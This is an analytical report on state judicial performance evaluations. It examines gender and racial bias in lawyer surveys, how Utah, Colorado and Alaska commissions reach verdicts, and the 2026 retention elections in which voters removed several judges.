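Surveys cover more of a judge's time, since the lawyers who answer may have seen the judge on dozens of days, but surveys also miss things. KSL's *Auditors say Utah courts need more oversight, accountability* reports that legislative auditors found judges who had passed their evaluations but were later publicly disciplined by the state supreme court for conduct the survey was supposed to measure.

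Judges may also behave better when they know that someone is watching. A stranger taking notes attracts little attention in a large city courthouse, but in juvenile courts and more rural courts, judges "almost always know when they are being observed", according to the Utah Judicial Performance Evaluation Commission's *Meeting Minutes* (2025). The New Hampshire recordings suggest that the evidence is still useful. Those judges knew about the camera and still signed papers, looked down and frowned, because they did not realize that they were doing it. Judges are more likely to suppress behavior they are aware of, such as bullying defendants, during a two-hour observation.

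The commission has considered having observers listen to audio recordings of hearings instead. Judges would not know which hearings an observer would hear, and one observer could sample ten short hearings from ten different weeks, which would improve the odds of catching something rare. But a listener cannot see where the judge is looking. At least six of the ten things the New Hampshire judges had not noticed about themselves, including the nodding, the angry face and the reading, would be hard or impossible to hear.

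## Finding and reducing bias in the ratings

Even a large survey with consistent scores will be biased if lawyers in general rate female judges slightly lower than male judges for the same conduct. Researchers look for bias by comparing groups of judges. One study that drew state courts' attention to the problem used a newspaper's survey to do this.

### The gap in Clark County

*Are Judicial Performance Evaluations Fair to Women and Minorities?* (Gill, Lazos and Waters, 2011) analyzes the *Las Vegas Review-Journal*'s surveys of lawyers in Clark County, Nevada, from 1998 to 2008. The last question was whether the lawyer would keep the judge on the bench, and the percentage who said yes was the judge's retention score. The data cover 95 judges, including 33 women and five members of racial minorities. Many judges appeared in several surveys, so there are 364 scores, averaging about 74.

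On average, male judges scored more than 10 points higher than female judges, and white judges more than 12 points higher than minority judges. The racial gap was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising because there were only five minority judges. Gary Burger had found similar gaps in ten years of Missouri Bar surveys, where men averaged 85.8 and women 76.7. Burger wrote that the cause could be bias, real differences in performance, or faults in the rating scales.

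To tell these explanations apart, Gill and colleagues collected facts about each judge that did not come from the survey:

- how often higher courts reversed the judge, compared with the average for that court;
- whether the judge first reached the bench by appointment or election;
- the rank of the judge's law school;
- years on the bench;
- the outcome of any disciplinary complaint, on a scale from 0 to 8;
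- whether the press had linked the judge to a scandal.

They put these into a regression along with the judge's sex and minority status. With the other characteristics held constant, appointed judges scored 1.8 points higher than elected ones. Scores fell by about a third of a point for each year on the bench, about two points for each step up the disciplinary scale, and 5.7 points for a scandal. Law school and reversal rate made no detectable difference. Again with the other characteristics held constant, women scored 11.3 points lower than men, and minority judges scored more than 14 points lower than white judges.

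### What the regression cannot rule out

A regression can test only the explanations that researchers have measured. In Clark County, the gap between men's and women's ratings grew slightly, from just over 10 points to 11.3, when the model included all the measures. If women had been rated lower because they had been in more scandals, for example, the gap would have shrunk once the model accounted for scandals. Differences in scandals, discipline, experience or route to the bench therefore don't explain the gap.

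Gill and colleagues also say that differences in talent and competence don't convincingly explain the gap. Their evidence here is weaker, because the model has no measure of how a judge behaves in court, such as preparation, patience or punctuality. The two measures closest to legal skill were unrelated to the scores, so adding them could hardly have changed the gap, whatever its cause. Reversal rates are an especially poor measure in Nevada, where only about 0.4% of cases led to an appeal. Gill and colleagues acknowledge leaving out other objective measures of quality, which are hard to get for state judges.

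The model also has no term for the type of court. Family cases are often bitter, and lawyers may rate any judge who hears them more harshly. *2016 Clark County Judicial Primary Voter Guide* (Gill, 2016) lists 2014 scores for six sitting judges, which suggest that this could matter. The two in general trial departments scored 61 and 71, while the four in family court scored 40, 47, 48 and 61. The 40 belonged to the only man among the four. Six judges can't show much, but if women sat in family court more often than men, the type of court would account for part of the gap. In Missouri, though, Burger found the gap in all three of the courts he studied.

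The estimate for minority judges is the least reliable because the 14-point effect is based on five people and depends heavily on who they are. None of them was a woman, so the data include no lawyers' ratings of minority women judges in Clark County.

The regression could also understate the bias. If women had to be better lawyers than men to become judges, fair ratings would be higher for women on average.

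The gap persisted in later surveys. When Gill extended the data to 2014, it was still about 11 points, although by then women held 47% of the judgeships in the survey. But a persistent gap does not by itself show bias. A commission could learn more from a filmed hearing, like the one that could test for halo. It would film the hearing twice, with a man and then a woman reading the judge's lines, and have each lawyer rate one version. None of the studies described here did this.

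### Gaps in the official programs

Supporters of official evaluation largely dismissed the early findings because they came from polls that states had not run. *Implicit Gender Bias in State-Sponsored Judicial Performance Evaluations* (Gill and Retzl, 2013) therefore examines Colorado, whose commissions use much more than a survey. Its preliminary analysis covers 623 evaluations of 387 judges between 2002 and 2012.

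Lawyers' retention scores for Colorado's judges averaged about 88. With other characteristics held constant, women on the trial courts scored 3.2 points lower than men, with a standard error of 0.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The gap for appellate judges was 3.0 points, but it rests on 29 judges, about six of them women. Both gaps are less than a third of Clark County's, and Gill and Retzl acknowledge that they are small. The gap among trial judges may have been larger than estimated, because one of the controls was whether lawyers thought a judge favored the prosecution or the defense. The same lawyers gave the retention scores, and if they were harsher on women in both answers, the control would have absorbed some of the bias.

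Gill and Retzl then looked at whether the commissions treated men and women with the same survey scores alike. A woman's odds of a positive recommendation were about a fifth of a man's (an odds ratio of 0.205). For example, if a man had a 99% chance of a positive recommendation (odds of 99 to 1), a woman with the same scores would have about a 95% chance (odds of about 20 to 1).

That would be a serious finding, but it rests on only nine cases, out of 623 evaluations, in which the commissions withheld a positive recommendation. The p-value is 0.051, and the odds ratios compatible with the data run from about 0.04 to 1, where 1 means no difference. Gill and Retzl reverse the result in one sentence, but their table and conclusion agree on its direction. They conclude that commissioners "add their own implicit biases" to those of the lawyers, but nine cases are far too few to support that.

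IAALS's *Leveling the Playing Field* looked at four states with long-standing programs and found that judges generally got high marks, but women and minority judges scored lower in a few areas.

Gill (2014), in *Implicit Bias in Judicial Performance Evaluations*, argues that gender and race bias persist in lawyer surveys that follow the ABA's guidelines, and that they are part of a wider problem with the surveys' design. The data again come from the Las Vegas newspaper's survey, so they don't independently confirm the Clark County gap, though the questions resemble the states'. The study is more useful for connecting bias with the difficulty of telling virtues apart. Scores on the 12 questions moved together so closely that a single factor accounts for about 88% of their variation. If one general opinion sets all the scores, any bias in that opinion will affect all of them, including the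 score for legal knowledge.

### Utah's tenth of a point

Gill and Oganesyan found that female judges scored lower than male judges in all five categories of Utah's 2012 and 2014 surveys. The table compares each gap with the standard deviation of judges' average scores in 2014. Both are in points on the five-point scale.

| Category | Women's scores, compared with men's | Significant at 5%? | Spread between judges | Gap as a share of the spread |
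|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal ability | −0.11 | No | 0.25 | 43% |
| Integrity and impartiality | −0.12 | No | 0.25 | 47% |
| Communication | −0.11 | Yes | 0.20 | 58% |
| Temperament | −0.13 | Yes | 0.21 | 62% |
| Administrative capacity | −0.10 | Yes | 0.16 | 64% |

Utah's judges score so close together that a gap of a tenth of a point on the five-point scale is about half the typical distance between a judge and the average. If the scores follow a bell curve and the whole gap is bias, a woman whose work belongs in the middle of the ranking would land between a quarter and a third of the way up from the bottom. The gap did not prevent anyone from being recommended in those years, since the commission backed every judge.

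The evidence for the gap is modest. Only 16 of the 71 judges were women, and the three significant estimates are each just over twice their standard error. The other two are 1.5 and 1.8 times theirs, so the results don't show that raters are biased about temperament but not about legal ability. The halo effect also makes the category scores nearly copies of one another, so the five estimates are not separate findings.

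Raters also chose different adjectives for men and women. They more often called men "knowledgeable" and "intelligent", but also "dismissive" and "arrogant", and more often called women "attentive", "patient" and "receptive". These choices fit familiar stereotypes, but they could also be accurate.

The adjectives are hard to reconcile with the scores. If women really were more patient and receptive and less arrogant, they should have scored higher on temperament, but it was their worst category relative to men. Perhaps raters expect patience from a woman and give her no credit for it. Or perhaps patient judges run late, which would lower their temperament scores because one of the items was about respecting people's time.

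### How a stereotype could get into a score

*Methodologies for Measuring Judicial Performance* (Elek and Rottman, 2014) uses psychology to explain bias against women judges. Americans tend to associate competence, dominance and independence with men, and warmth and kindness with women. They also tend to associate high-status jobs with men, and recent law students associated judging with men. These associations can influence a rating without the rater knowing, and people can hold them about their own group. A 1993 study in Colorado found that both male and female lawyers rated female judges lower than male judges.

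Stereotypes can most easily affect ratings when a survey question asks for an inference. In an example from Gill and colleagues, a lawyer asked whether a judge is "routinely late" may be stricter with a judge who already seems disorganized. Asking how many times the judge was late in the past year only requires the lawyer to remember.

Raters can shift their standards in this way without noticing. In one experiment that Elek and Rottman describe, people compared a man and a woman for the job of police chief, one with street smarts and the other with formal education. They rated whichever qualification the man had as more important. A lawyer who is free to decide what good demeanor requires can do the same. Women judges report that lawyers see them as weak if they do not take control of the courtroom and as discourteous if they do.

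Lawyers rate judges anonymously, from memory, and often several at a time, which may make bias in their ratings worse. Gill and Retzl cite research that links anonymity, haste and reliance on memory to more bias. Commissions can do little about the anonymity, since lawyers would not respond without it.

If vague questions let stereotypes affect ratings, the gap should be widest on the vaguest questions. Utah's gap was largest for temperament and smallest for administrative capacity, as predicted, but the difference of 0.03 could easily be due to chance. In 2004 Missouri's state bar revised its survey to follow the ABA's guidelines more closely, going from five rating categories to 16. The gaps by sex and race then grew, and two Black women whom lawyers had previously rated as worth retaining received negative recommendations. But the new categories included traits such as decisiveness and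 courteousness, so Missouri mainly tested a longer survey, and the effect of more concrete questions is still unclear.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Elek and Rottman, with Brian Cutler, had criticized the ABA-style surveys in 2012 for unclear questions and response scales that did not match the questions. The National Center for State Courts, where Elek and Rottman worked, had a chance to fix these problems when Illinois made evaluation mandatory for its trial judges and hired the center to redesign the survey.

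The team reviewed 22 state surveys and four model ones, then rewrote or removed questions that asked lawyers to guess at a judge's personality. They clarified the response scales, added structured free recall of the judge's conduct just before the ratings, and limited the survey to lawyers who had worked with the judge. They watched three lawyers fill in the form to see where it confused them, then tried it with five volunteer judges and about 100 lawyers. The final version had 59 rating questions and five optional comment fields.

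In the first year of Illinois's program, scores for male and female judges did not differ significantly, overall or in any of the five categories. Answers to different questions were also less correlated than in Utah, with an average correlation between 0.15 and 0.50 in Illinois, compared with 0.55 or more for pairs of questions within one category in Utah. So Illinois lawyers seem to have answered each question separately rather than repeating one opinion of the judge.

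This is the best evidence that a redesign can help, but it is not proof. Elek and Rottman were assessing their own organization's survey, and they do not report the size of the difference between men and women or the number of judges. They give only an upper limit of 0.95 for the *t* statistic, the difference divided by its standard error. If the standard error was about 0.06 points, as in Utah, the observed gap could have been as large as 0.057 points, and the data would be compatible with a true gap of up to about 0.17, so a gap the size of Utah's could remain. They also had no earlier results to compare with, and they recommend further research on whether the survey is fair to minority judges.

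Because Illinois changed everything at once, it can't show which change mattered. The table separates the remedies.

| Remedy | How it should help | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about specific behavior | Leaves less for the rater to infer | Part of the Illinois redesign; Missouri's longer form did not help |
| Label the scale clearly | Makes it harder to apply a different standard to each judge | Part of the Illinois redesign; not tested separately |
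| Prompt raters to recall incidents | Replaces a general impression with memories | Experiments on other job ratings; part of the Illinois redesign |
| Use several kinds of evidence | Other sources can correct the survey | Colorado does this, but its lawyers' scores still show a gap |
| Hide the judge's identity from commissioners | Removes a cue for their own bias | Utah does this; no results reported |

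Utah has tried to reduce bias in its evaluations since 2016. *Implicit Bias in Attorney Evaluation of Judges* (Acosta, 2019) includes a summary of the changes by the commission's director. The survey now has "focusing questions" that help lawyers recall their latest appearances before the judge. Commissioners have had training in implicit bias, and they start their review without knowing the judge's name or demographic details. The blind review is sensible, but it can't correct bias already in the lawyers' ratings, such as if they scored a woman a tenth of a point too low.

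Utah could test whether its changes worked by comparing the gap between the ratings of men and women judges before and after October 2017, when it first used the new questions. Because it has so few women judges, it would need data from several election cycles.

Using several kinds of evidence helps only if the sources do not share a bias. Elek and Rottman warn that similarly biased sources can reinforce one another. They cite research in which supervisors' written comments on minority employees emphasized social skills over technical ability, and they say courtroom observers could also be influenced by stereotypes if the criteria are vague. Kalil reports that some judges have received survey comments about their race or gender. A commission that reads a low score and then a hostile comment may think it has two pieces of evidence against a judge, when both may come from the same prejudiced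 lawyer.

### Adding points to the scores

Before the county's 2014 judicial primary, Gill recommended that voters reading the newspaper's results add about 10 to 12 points to the scores of women judges and about 15 to 18 to those of minority judges. A voter who must decide next week cannot wait for a better survey but can adjust the scores, just as someone would add two pounds to the reading of a bathroom scale that always reads two pounds light.

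The correction is right only if the whole gap is bias, which the regression does not establish. Suppose a woman scores 60 and a man 68. Adding the full 11 points puts her ahead with 71, but if only half the gap is bias, her corrected score is 65.5 and he is still ahead. The advice for minority judges is even riskier because it rests on very few people and goes beyond the 14 points in the 2011 study. A voter who applied both corrections to a minority woman would add 25 to 30 points, even though the data for 1998 to 2008 included no minority women.

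Even if the average correction is right, it may be wrong for a particular judge. Some women probably lose 20 points to prejudice and others none, and adding 11 to each woman's score doesn't change how the women rank against each other. A judge's scores can also vary widely between surveys. One woman on the trial bench scored 60, 82, 78 and 71 in four successive surveys, and a constant correction doesn't help decide which of those is closest to the truth. The 11-point figure can't be used in other states either, since Colorado's gap was about three points.

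If an official program published scores that depended on a judge's sex and race, it would probably also face a constitutional challenge. Elek and Rottman oppose an Australian proposal to evaluate women judges by different criteria because they think it could legitimize the stereotypes. Adding points is less drastic because it keeps the criteria the same. But a woman whose published score included a bonus for her sex would have trouble persuading a skeptical voter that she had earned the rest of it.

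Gill's figures are more useful for testing how far to trust the survey. A voter can compare a woman's score with her rivals' scores, first as reported and then with 11 points added to hers. If she compares well both times, or badly both times, the bias does not affect that decision. If the result changes, the voter should rely on other evidence, such as written decisions or reports from the courtroom.

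## Reaching a verdict on a judge, and what follows from it

A commission has to tell voters something before the election, even though its scores are noisy and possibly biased. Utah, Colorado and Alaska collect much the same evidence but use different rules to reach a verdict. The choice of rule matters most for the few judges on whom the evidence is mixed.

### How three states decide

Utah relies most on numbers. Utah Code's *Judicial Performance Evaluation Commission Act* sets *minimum standards* that a judge must meet before the commission will presume that she is fit to stay in office. She must average at least 65% in each of three survey categories (legal ability, temperament and integrity, and administrative performance) and have no more than one public sanction from the state supreme court in the current term. Counsel Stack's *Certification standards* (2026), a copy of the current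 law, has the same figures. On a scale from 1 to 5, 65% of the way up is 3.6, which was also the minimum in 2014. The commission can add standards by a two-thirds vote, and procedural fairness is now one of them.

The commission can go against the presumption in either direction if it finds "substantial countervailing evidence" and explains why in its report. Any finding needs at least six votes. Eight of the 13 members make a quorum, so without this rule a majority of five could decide what voters read about a judge.

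Colorado's commissions vote on whether a judge meets standards in areas such as demeanor and case management, and explain the result in a written narrative. Alaska's council does roughly the same and adds a recommendation to vote yes or no. Alaska law requires the evaluation but only permits the recommendation, according to the Alaska Judicial Council's *2026 Alaska Judges Standing for Retention* (2026).

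| | Utah | Colorado | Alaska |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A presumption based on scores and discipline | The commissioners' reading of all the evidence | The council's reading of all the evidence |
| Votes for an unfavorable finding | At least 6 of 13 members | More votes against the judge than for | 4 of 7, counting the chief justice, who votes only if it would change the result |
| If the members cannot agree | No determination | A tie counts as favorable | The chief justice breaks a 3–3 tie; no recommendation if neither side reaches four votes |
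| What voters learn about the vote | The totals | The totals | How each member voted |
| The judge's reply | A response and an interview, then up to 100 words in the report | A short response | An interview with the council; the judge can also buy space for a statement in the voter pamphlet |

The rule for handling ties can determine what voters are told. In 2026 a commission in Mesa County, Colorado, split 4–4 on Judge JenniLynn Lawrence, with concerns about her legal knowledge and diligence, and the law treated the tie as a favorable finding. In Alaska the chief justice would have broken the tie, and in Utah there would have been no finding. Utah's rule is more honest, but less useful to a voter who wants a yes or a no.

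### A judge close to the minimum

A fixed minimum score treats every judge alike, but it can fail a judge who deserves to pass. Suppose that a judge's true score for legal ability, the average she would get if everyone who knew her work replied, is 3.7. She gets about 60 answers, as Utah's judges did on average in 2012 and 2014, so her average has a standard error of about 0.117 points. Her true score is 0.1 points, or 0.86 standard errors, above the minimum of 3.6. If the errors follow a bell curve, she will fail about one time in five, which is also how often a judge whose true score is 3.5 will pass.

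The table gives the chance of failing for three judges who all deserve to pass.

| True score | 20 answers | 60 answers | 220 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | 31% | 20% | 5% |
| 3.8 | 16% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 3.9 | 7% | 0.5% | close to zero |

Few judges could ever collect 220 answers, so more surveying will not fix this.

A judge in Utah has to reach the minimum score in each of three survey categories. If the errors in the three were independent, a judge with a true score of 3.7 in all of them would fail at least one about half the time (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49, where 0.8 is her chance of passing each one). But the same people supply most of the answers in all three, and the scores rise and fall together, so her chance of failing is much closer to one in five. This is a rare case where the halo effect helps a judge. Bias could hurt her more, because losing a tenth of a point, about the gap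 between Utah's male and female judges, would put her exactly on the minimum, where she would fail half the time.

A narrow failure is also weaker evidence than it looks because most judges score far above the minimum. The average for legal ability in 2014 was 4.27, and the reliability of the judges' averages was about 0.78. The best estimate of a judge's true score pulls her result toward the average in proportion to the unreliability, so for a judge who scores 3.5 it is:

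4.27 − 0.78 × (4.27 − 3.5) ≈ 3.67

Her true score is more likely than not above 3.6. This assumes that judges' true scores follow a bell curve, which may not hold if there are a few very poor judges. Still, Utah is right to let its commission overrule the number and to make it give reasons. Commissioners should probably treat any score between 3.4 and 3.8 as inconclusive and look closely at the other evidence.

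The commission may have recommended a judge who scored below the minimum. In 2014 the lowest score for legal ability in Gill and Oganesyan's data was 3.47, and the commission recommended every judge. But the two researchers sorted the questions into their own categories, so that judge's official score could have been above the minimum.

### Alaska's judges in 2026

Alaska had 21 judges on the ballot in November 2026. The Alaska Judicial Council recommended "yes" on 18 and "no" on two, and made no recommendation on one, according to its *Report to the Community about Judges on the November Ballot* (2026). The "no" recommendations were the council's first since 2014.

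One of them was for Kelly Lawson, a superior court judge in Kenai since 2023. The Alaska Judicial Council voted 6–0 that she did not meet its standards for temperament and integrity. In its evaluation, *Kelly J. Lawson*, the council found that she performed acceptably on the bench but "lacked patience, dignity, and courtesy in her communications with court employees". It concluded that the friction had impeded the court's work and that administrators had tried to improve matters without much success.

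The survey ratings alone would not have led to this verdict. The table compares Lawson's overall performance ratings with those of Marianna Carpeneti, the Juneau judge on whom the council made no recommendation. The ratings come from the Alaska Division of Elections' voter pamphlet, in *Superior Court Judge Kelly J. Lawson, Third Judicial District* (2026) and *Superior Court Judge Marianna C. Carpeneti, First Judicial District*.

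| Who rated the judge | Lawson | Carpeneti |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Court employees | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Peace officers | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| Social service professionals | none | 3.5 |
| Jurors | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Average of the groups | 3.97 | 3.8 |

Lawson's average is in the council's "good" range and would have passed under a rule like Utah's. The average gives jurors, who saw her only during trials, as much weight as lawyers. Court employees gave her the lowest score, but even they rated her temperament "acceptable". The council based its finding on court records, an interview with Lawson and what employees told it, and it learned something from talking to people that its scores mostly did not show.

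Voters had to take much of this on trust. KYUK's *Alaska Judicial Council takes rare step of recommending 'no' votes* notes that the evaluation describes no specific incidents. The council may have left them out because any incident in a small courthouse would identify the employee. The integrity finding is harder to follow, because lawyers and peace officers rated Lawson's integrity as excellent and the council found no problem in her financial disclosures, disciplinary record or handling of conflicts of interest. A reader cannot tell what she did to fail that standard, unless the council counted her treatment of staff twice.

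Lawson doesn't mention the finding in her statement in the pamphlet. She wrote that she would continue "being patient, prepared, fair and impartial to all those who appear before me", which does not cover the people who work for her.

The case against Martin Fallon, a district court judge in Kenai, was easier to check. Alaska does not pay judges who have left a decision pending for more than six months. According to the council's evaluation, Fallon left a case undecided for eight months, until another judge stuck a note on the file, and meanwhile signed affidavits that he had nothing overdue. The state supreme court had publicly reprimanded him for this in 2024. Five council members voted against him and one abstained. Under Utah's rule, a single public sanction would not have removed the presumption that he was fit for office.

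The groups that rated Carpeneti disagreed. The 2.3 came from 18 peace officers, while 108 lawyers gave her 4.1 for impartiality, according to Sabbatini (2026), in *Judge Marianna Carpeneti, in historic first, does not get yes/no retention advisory*. Eighteen answers are enough to show that the officers' low opinion was not due to chance. It could reflect unfairness that lawyers overlooked or forgave. But officers often come to court as prosecution witnesses, and a judge who excludes their evidence will annoy them whether or not she is right. The council found no matters of concern in her other records, including appeals and ethics files.

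Three council members voted against Carpeneti, two voted for her and two abstained, so neither side had the four votes it needed. If a simple majority of the votes cast had been enough, the council would have told voters to remove her. Alaska publishes each member's vote, and the records show that the three public members voted no, one lawyer and the chief justice voted yes, and the other two lawyers abstained. The chief justice's vote was decisive, because a "no" from her would have been the fourth.

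Council rules direct members to abstain if they are friends or close relatives of the judge, and lawyers to abstain if they have a case before her or soon will. The rules are sensible, but they keep lawyers from voting more often than lay members. In a small legal community, the people who know a judge's work best may regularly have to abstain.

Carpeneti wrote in her questionnaire for the council that she was probably "about where one would expect a judge to be four years into the job", and voters kept her. In the initial count, they retained 19 of the 21 judges and rejected Lawson and Fallon, with 58% and 59% voting "no", according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Alaska voters on track to reject 2 Kenai judges* (2026).

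### Two verdicts on one Colorado judge

Colorado's commissions gave unfavorable findings to three of the 123 judges on the 2026 ballot. The most disputed finding was for Dina Christiansen, a trial judge in the state's rural northeast since October 2024. Her local commission voted 5–2 that she did not meet the standards. It was concerned about her temperament, legal analysis and courtroom management. Lawyers had reported that she was "unnecessarily confrontational", and the commission thought some of her rulings were rushed or poorly supported.

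Colorado law requires a commission to evaluate a new judge within two years of appointment, tell her what it found and give her a chance to respond. If necessary, she then goes through an improvement plan before the evaluation that voters see. The local commission skipped this step for lack of time, as Colorado Politics' *Local party leaders, incoming judge among members of judicial performance commission* (2026) reports. Christiansen complained to the state commission, which normally evaluates appellate judges. It could not overturn the local finding, so it published its own next to it, which was unprecedented. After reading her decisions and watching her in court, it voted 8–0 that she met the standards under the circumstances, and recommended an improvement plan.

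The two commissions were partly answering different questions. The local commission asked whether Christiansen was doing the job well enough, while the state commission was also correcting an unfair process. Being denied feedback doesn't make a judge's rulings any better researched, but it was relevant to whether voters should give her six more years, because a judge who has never heard the criticism may still fix the problem. The state commission could have said that directly. Instead, it said she "meets performance standards" while also wanting her on an improvement plan, which looked like a contradiction to voters.

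Christiansen replied that the local narrative was "not based on objective data". In surveys about her, 93% of lawyers and 82% of other respondents said that she met the standards. Retention scores from Colorado lawyers averaged about 88 between 2002 and 2012, so the lawyers' figure is respectable, although the question may have changed since then. If a local commission finds against a judge who meets the standards according to 93% of the lawyers surveyed, it should explain what it saw that they did not.

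She lost by 16 points. Voters rejected three judges in all, and a fourth who had received a negative evaluation resigned before election day, according to the Colorado Accountability Project newsletter *Three judges were not retained at the last election* (2026), which takes its figures from the news site Complete Colorado.

Other Colorado judges did get the early feedback that Christiansen missed. In El Paso County, Judge Samorreyan Burney completed an improvement plan for her courtroom administration and communication, and her commission then voted unanimously in her favor. Jeremy Boyce, a county judge in Crowley County, had feedback and two mentors, but his commission found that his work got worse and voted unanimously against him. Boyce accepted the criticism and wrote, "I was wrong and will make things right." The commission did not publish his survey scores because too few people had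 replied. A program that required a minimum number of survey replies might have been unable to reach a verdict on him, but the commission could still describe his late orders and improper involvement in plea negotiations in its narrative.

### Utah's one negative review

Utah's commission reviewed 57 judges on the 2026 ballot, and only one received a negative review. All 13 commissioners voted that Trent Nelson, who hears mostly low-level misdemeanors in Weber County, did not meet the standards. He fell short on legal ability, integrity, temperament and procedural fairness, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Only one Utah judge on this year’s ballot received a negative review* (2026). Some survey respondents called him impatient and demeaning, and one wrote that he "indulges in extreme rhetoric and lecturing".

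Nelson replied that he was "happy to receive feedback" and that the courtroom observers had been "universally positive" and were all confident that he would treat them fairly. If he was right, the commission gave the survey more weight than the observers' reports even on procedural fairness, the one quality that observers go to court to assess. That can be justified, because observers see a judge for only a few hours, while lawyers and staff see the judge all year. Judges in small courts also usually know when an observer is there.

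A reporter from the newspaper who later visited Nelson's court saw him help defendants arrange payments they could afford. Nelson also told repeat offenders when he thought they had been caught doing "dumb things". One person could see that as candor and another as contempt, so the survey respondents and the observers may have been describing the same behavior.

Nelson was the first Utah judge in a decade to stay on the ballot after a negative review. The previous one was Su Chon in 2016. The commission voted 7–2 against her, but the voters in her district kept her.

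Most judges in that position retire. The commission must give a judge its report at least 45 days before the deadline to declare as a candidate. The judge has 15 days to respond and, if the finding is unfavorable, can ask for an interview. The report becomes public only if the judge decides to run. This removes some poor judges without a public fight, but outsiders can't count them. In 2026, one of the 57 judges who chose to run had a negative review, and the share of all Utah judges who fell short must be at least as high.

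### Whether voters follow the verdict

The three states' commissions found in favor of 194 of the 201 judges on their 2026 ballots, even if Christiansen counts as a failure. It makes sense that the figure is high, because merit selection screens applicants and some weak judges leave early. Susanne DiPietro, who directs Alaska's council, says "no" recommendations are so rare because of the screening. But her council also nominates the judges it later evaluates, so when it finds against one, it also admits that it may have chosen badly. Lawyers' generous ratings also raise the figure.

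When nearly every verdict is favorable, elections give few chances to see whether evaluations influence voters. In 2012, after Utah's first evaluations, all 26 judges kept their seats with about 80% of the vote, and those who had also faced voters in 2006 came within two points of their earlier results, as the American Judges Association's blog noted, quoting The Salt Lake Tribune. The commission's director at the time said that not many people had seen the information. That is a plausible explanation for the similar results, but the commission had recommended all the judges, so voters who read and followed its advice would also have kept them all. The results are evidence that good reviews did not add votes, but they don't show how a bad review would have affected the vote.

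Alaska's 2026 result is a better test, because two judges had bad reviews. DiPietro told KYUK for *Alaska voters fire two Kenai judges, following judicial council's recommendation* (2026) that she did not know for sure, but that voters appeared to have used the evaluations. The makeup of the electorate also supports her view. Lawson and Fallon worked in Kenai, but the whole Third Judicial District, including Anchorage, votes on them. Most of the roughly 120,000 people who voted on each judge had probably never heard of either, so a bad local reputation could not easily have produced those margins. News coverage of the recommendations, however, may have influenced voters as much as the pamphlet did.

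Alaska's judges were also vulnerable at the polls. In 2022, 19 of them kept their seats with less than 60% of the vote, a record low, according to KTOO's *Voter approval of Alaska judges is at an all-time low* (2022). All 19 had positive recommendations. One voter told KTOO he had voted against every judge because he liked "fresh blood". Albert Klumpp, a statistician who studies retention elections, thinks the trend is a vote against the system and has little to do with the judges.

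If an ordinary Alaska judge now gets between 55% and 60% of the vote, the "no" recommendations lowered Lawson's and Fallon's shares by roughly 15 points. A Utah judge who starts at 80% would still be retained after a drop of that size, as Chon was in 2016. So whether a negative review removes a judge may depend more on how many voters were going to vote "no" anyway than on how carefully voters read the review.

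According to Sabbatini, Alaska's judicial council had made 12 "no" recommendations about nine judges before 2026. Voters had removed only six judges in the state's history, so they followed at most half of those recommendations.

Lawyers' opinions have even less effect when no official body passes them on to voters. In the Nebraska bar association's 2026 poll of lawyers, only 38.5% of those polled about Judge Cindy Volkmer thought she should stay in office, and she was the only one of 48 judges whose result fell short of a recommendation. *48 Nebraska judges all leading up-or-down votes to stay in office* (Wendling, 2026) reports that she was leading with 75% of the vote at the time of the count. The closest race was that of Marlon Polk, the first Black judge on the state's district courts, who had 56% of the vote and whom the lawyers had recommended.

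### Whether judges improve

Utah's commission says its evaluations make judges better, citing a study by University of Utah graduate students that it summarized in a press release carried by Utah Business. According to the release, average scores have risen notably since 2012. Judges who went through several cycles scored higher in later terms than in their first, and judges who received feedback on particular weaknesses did better afterwards. Judges with scores well below their colleagues' were 25% more likely to step down.

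The last finding could also explain the rising average. Suppose that 18 of a court's 20 judges score 4.3 and two score 3.5, for an average of 4.22. If the two leave and their replacements score 4.3, the average rises to 4.3 although no judge has improved. The public still gets better judges, but the gain comes from replacing judges rather than from feedback.

Departures cannot explain why the same judges scored higher later. Chance can explain part of the increase. A judge who scores 3.5 has probably had some bad luck with her respondents, and by the earlier calculation she would score about 3.67 on average the next time, even if she ignored the feedback. The judges who get the most feedback are the ones with the lowest scores, so this effect would make feedback look useful even if it did nothing. Judges may also get better with practice. Utah has also changed its survey several times since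 2012. It added questions in 2014 and prompts to recall specific hearings in 2017, and either change could have raised scores.

Feedback may still help judges. Most judges in the eight-state survey said evaluation had helped them, and the New Hampshire judges who watched themselves on film noticed faults they had not known about. A fair test would compare judges who were equally weak at the start and got different amounts of feedback. Utah's midterm evaluations come close to this. Each judge gets a report in the third year of the term, and the commission must identify those who would fail a standard. Judges just below and just above the minimum are almost equally good, so if the ones below improve more by the fifth year, the warning probably helped. But very few judges score that low, so Utah would have to pool many years of results.

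Judge Lawson in Alaska had help from administrators and Judge Boyce in Colorado had two mentors, but their evaluators thought neither improved enough. Two cases are weak evidence that such help doesn't work, especially since judges who respond well to private advice rarely make the news.

### Whether a good evaluation protects an unpopular ruling

Evaluating judges on process is meant to let them rule without fear, but half of the Utah judges interviewed in the 1990s thought it did the opposite, and some of the 2026 narratives would worry them. In Pueblo County, Colorado, a commission voted 7–3 against Judge William Alexander, citing rudeness, possible bias and allegations of improper private contact with one side. It also wrote that lawyers generally knew him to favor the defense in sentencing, and that this made it harder for prosecutors to negotiate. The same commission wrote that another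 judge gave "more lenient" sentences at times and that a third "continues to lack impartiality", but it approved both. All three had been public defenders. The commission unanimously approved another judge who had been a prosecutor.

The commission may have been right about all four. A judge who favors one side regardless of the facts is not impartial, and lawyers who appear before him every week may be the only people who notice. But a judge is allowed to choose lenient sentences within the legal range. To show bias, the commission would have had to compare Alexander's sentences with his colleagues' in similar cases. Instead it cites the opinions of lawyers, some of whom had lost sentencing arguments in his court. Alexander did not use his right to reply. A judge in Pueblo who reads these narratives has a reason to sentence more harshly before the next evaluation.

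Voters can also punish a judge for a ruling. In 2024 two conservative groups campaigned against Adolf Zeman, an Anchorage judge who had ruled that Alaska's way of paying for some home-schooled students' private tuition violated the state constitution. The state's judicial council recommended keeping him, although its members spent more time on him than on the other 18 judges combined, according to KTOO's *Judicial Council recommends Alaskans keep all judges, including figure behind correspondence ruling*. He had 53% of the vote in the early count, the narrowest margin among the 19 judges.

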